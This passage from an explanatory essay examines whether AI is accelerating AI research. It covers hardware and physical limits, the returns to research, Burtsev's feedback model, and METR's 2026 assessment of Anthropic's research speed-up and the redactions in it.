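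Each part of the supply chain has its own delays. A silicon wafer typically spends about three months in a chip factory, and a new factory takes years to build. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Data centers for the finished chips can be set up much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI says that in 2024 it installed 100,000 chips in an existing factory building in Memphis in 122 days. New power plants and high-voltage lines often take several years, including time for permits.

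An AI could shorten some of these steps by planning them better, but that would not remove local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money is another constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, companies already invest nearly a trillion dollars a year in AI infrastructure, and producing chips much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

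A single laboratory's computing power could grow faster than the world's supply if the laboratory bought or rented existing chips. Many may be available, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. But this is a one-time gain, and a laboratory that started with a tenth of the world's chips could increase its share at most tenfold. It would gain much less by redirecting its own research chips to experiments. If 90 per cent of them already run experiments, moving the other 10 per cent would increase the computing power for experiments by only 11 per cent.

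Better AI systems can also earn the money to pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in one of their models but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software.

### How far chips are from physical limits

Benthall's table lists "the limit of the hardware" as a single bound on speed, but this limit rises whenever somebody builds more chips or designs better ones. The laws of physics set a much more distant one. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, include Landauer's limit among the constraints on self-improvement. It is the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit:

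minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, draws about 700 watts and can perform around 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits inside the chip, but even if it erases 1,000, the H100 uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

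Ordinary silicon chips will probably stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit, since they also lose energy in their wiring and through leaking current. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that such chips could become roughly 200 times more energy-efficient than the best chips available then. If efficiency doubled every two years, that improvement would take about 15 years.

Landauer's limit on the minimum energy a computer must use applies only to erasing information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so avoid the limit. Nobody has yet built a reversible processor that can compete with ordinary chips.

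## Whether AI-assisted research is speeding up

AI systems already help build better AI systems, but the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Economists compare the two effects using a single number.

### The returns to research

Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. The returns to research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If the returns are 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient.

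Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But if the returns are r, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. The table shows ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, if the first one takes a year.

| Returns, r | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
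|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 512 years | 1,023 years |

Progress speeds up if returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Improvements get harder to find in every row, including the top one, so diminishing returns in that everyday sense do not rule out an explosion.

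Nobody has precisely measured the returns for frontier AI research. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought gave 1.2 as their best guess and considered values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a wider range than the whole table covers. The returns are hard to measure partly because software and computing power improved together. If software efficiency appears to triple every year while research effort doubles, the returns are about 1.6. But if half of those efficiency doublings came from larger training runs, the returns are about 0.8. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could be off by nearly a factor of ten, which makes estimates of the returns uncertain too.

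A recent speed-up is weak evidence about the returns to research effort. Suppose a field has built up ten years' worth of effort, and AI then doubles the field's yearly effort. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, whatever the returns. If effort stays at the new level, the field will have built up 30 years' worth after another decade. If each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress, the field will then be progressing a third more slowly than before AI arrived.

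### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies* that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have not justified the rapid, sustained growth they assume. One reason he gives is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess.

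Bloom's figures show a steep fall in output per researcher, but they are compatible with returns to research well above 1. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times in total. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, so the returns were about 5. If denser chips had done the research themselves, returns this high would have been enough for progress to accelerate. However, this calculation counts gains as returns to research even though they also required ever more expensive factories, and AI software may behave differently from chips.

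Whether progress in computer chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score ten times as much. If a program gains 400 points per decade, its rating therefore grows linearly, while the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion depends on how much more research a better system can do, which a chess rating does not measure.

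Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to answer. Even if the returns start at 1.2, progress accelerates only while they stay above 1. If they fall by 0.05 each time software efficiency doubles, acceleration stops after four doublings, when software is 16 times as efficient as at the start.

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam made a related argument in 2014. He assumed, though nobody has tested this, that designing a mind of intelligence N takes an effort of N². A machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as the machine. However, this result requires the machine to start from nothing and have only as long as the team had. If the machine adds to the team's work, the same assumption gives returns of 0.5, as in the last row of the table. The machine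 would then keep improving, but each doubling of its intelligence would take twice as long as the last.

### Why delays matter

A better model cannot speed up research until somebody has trained it, tested it and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model of a whole laboratory, with its people and computers as well as its AI systems. He defines a reproduction number:

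R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra gain in capability leads to larger gains in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold of 1 from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

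If AI systems do all the research on fixed chips and none of the benefit is lost, R equals the returns to research. If the returns are 1.4 but only 60 per cent of the benefit is kept, R is 0.84 and the loop does not sustain itself. A laboratory could therefore raise R above 1 by improving how it checks and adopts AI-written work, without a more intelligent model.

Faster research cannot make the loop arbitrarily fast. If τ is the length of a development cycle, the growth rate of an extra gain can approach but not exceed

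ln R / τ

If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain doubles in about five and a half years at one moderate pace of research. Doubling the pace reduces this to 3.7 years, but even an unlimited pace cannot bring it below 1.9 years, because the gain can grow at most 1.2-fold per cycle. Cutting the cycle to three months would halve that minimum.

So a laboratory could cross the threshold and show no obvious change for years. A laboratory with many chips and researchers can also progress rapidly with R below 1. Burtsev concludes that researchers can't tell from benchmark trends alone whether a loop has become self-amplifying. They would have to estimate both the feedback and the growing difficulty over several successive cycles.

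He also shows how the amplification could end. In one version of the model, σ is 2/(1 − x), where x is 0 at today's capability and 1 at the limit of the current approach. If χ × a stays at 4, R starts at 2 and falls to 1 halfway to the limit. Beyond that point, the loop damps new gains instead of amplifying them. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit.

Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Together they reach 1.1 and cross the threshold, which neither could do alone. Measurements at a single company could therefore miss a feedback loop that spans the industry. Burtsev presents his scenarios as demonstrations of how the model behaves, not as forecasts.

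### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

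The METR team interviewed about 15 key staff members and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on efficiency and computing power, headcounts, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses results from many benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and a single capability score for each model. Anthropic added many of its own tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

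| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period were a quarter higher, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

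The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of these between July and October. These internal models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that a reader could argue this from the public models alone.

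### How much faster the researchers work

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls. In October, people using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

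Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt interprets a fourfold gain as meaning that the company would be equally happy if its employees had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Even if a 12-fold gain in that sense were real, his formula for research output would give only a 3.9-fold speed-up without more computing power for experiments.

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the survey's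 sample size and the framing of its questions.

Records of work avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they can overstate gains in productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa argues that, if each line was as useful as before, coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

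METR concludes that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Interviewees told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

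### What Anthropic removed

The public can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but not to publish that evidence. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

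McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would significantly slow progress over the following 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The redactions matter most for this forecast because outsiders can check whether a benchmark trend is plausible but can't check whether a laboratory is about to run short of useful experiments.

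### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

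It states with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training runs kept growing, but not at an increasing rate. The implied speedup in software progress is therefore larger than the headline figure. If half of the earlier progress came from bigger training runs and that half continued at the same pace, the other half would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

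Companies use computing power for research to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release, as Denain and Wu point out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overlooked research computing power. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas and test code, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for testing, and some of the resulting speed-up comes from that increase.

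Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles research labour and the laboratory doubles its research computing, progress doubles. Tadepalli then credits AI with 55 per cent of the gain and computing power with 45 per cent. Applying the same split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the whole speed-up to AI and 36 per cent to research computing. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes an Anthropic researcher who described being limited only by ideas and computing power, no longer by code.

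The argument assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same as the last, but an extra chip for research may have to come from training or serving customers. According to Barlark, AI would get the full 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research computing. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic might have been slow to move chips into research. METR's figure would hold only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which he finds very hard to believe.

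Tadepalli infers this expansion of research computing from the company's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of how many chips Anthropic's researchers used. How much of the speedup he credits to AI is also partly a choice. In his formula, doubling labour alone raises progress 1.46-fold, doubling computing power alone raises it 1.37-fold, and doubling both doubles it. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made them more useful, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole increase. But if a regulator had frozen the number of research chips, progress would have risen only 1.46-fold. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research computing would be an effective way to slow AI development.

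The case with fixed hardware is the relevant one for judging what a system can do by rewriting itself. Anthropic's training runs were growing and it was constantly collecting new results, so METR measured a research loop with growing resources, not self-modification alone.

Revenue is also part of this loop, because it pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But total growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share increased.

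### Checkable tasks and the wider world

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Anthropic's index favours work that is easy to check, such as writing a program that passes tests, and METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up. Passing tests can also be a poor guide to usefulness. In a March 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

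The index could also understate progress, since METR has seen evidence that it sometimes grows more slowly than the models' real-world effects. A model that goes from completing 90 per cent of a job to completing all of it may gain only a few points on a test, but a company could then stop assigning a person to finish the work.

In either case, the index doesn't measure predictive power. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on checkable tasks without their Brier scores on a test such as ForecastBench falling twice as fast. Better coding and mathematics can help a system build forecasting models and analyse existing data, but missing data and growing errors limit these gains as they do any others.

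### The companies' warning thresholds

Anthropic has a formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in its safety policy from July 2026. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

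In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's central estimate is close to 2, but the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either answer. Because the first condition also counts expected progress, Anthropic could meet it before any benchmark shows a doubling. Tadepalli's argument is relevant to the second condition, because extra research computing is an input even if the company bought it because of AI.

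In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called that more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

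METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

AI companies set different thresholds for self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, one test for the most serious level is met if a full generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. A laboratory that doubled its speed would meet Anthropic's first condition but still be far below that level.

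### Extrapolating from one doubling

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such a calculation can give short dates because each gain shortens the time to the next. Suppose a laboratory now makes two years' worth of its old progress in one year, and its pace doubles after every two years' worth. The next two years' worth takes six months, the next takes three, and all progress after the first year fits into the second. If the laboratory starts from the same measured pace but stays at twice its old rate, it needs five years to make ten years' worth of progress.

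Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up research. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is a reason to take short timelines more seriously, but it does not show which trend to extend. In February 2026, Kwa published an eight-parameter model that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research around 2032, according to METR's summary. By November, a projection from Anthropic's internal data that thezvi quotes suggested that nearly full automation was plausible at the end of 2027.

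A clearer test would be whether progress keeps accelerating once AI's share of the work stops rising. While that share grows, it increases total research effort, so progress can speed up even if the returns to research are below 1. METR found that AI's contribution at Anthropic was still increasing in October 2026, so its data can't yet show whether progress would keep accelerating without that increase.
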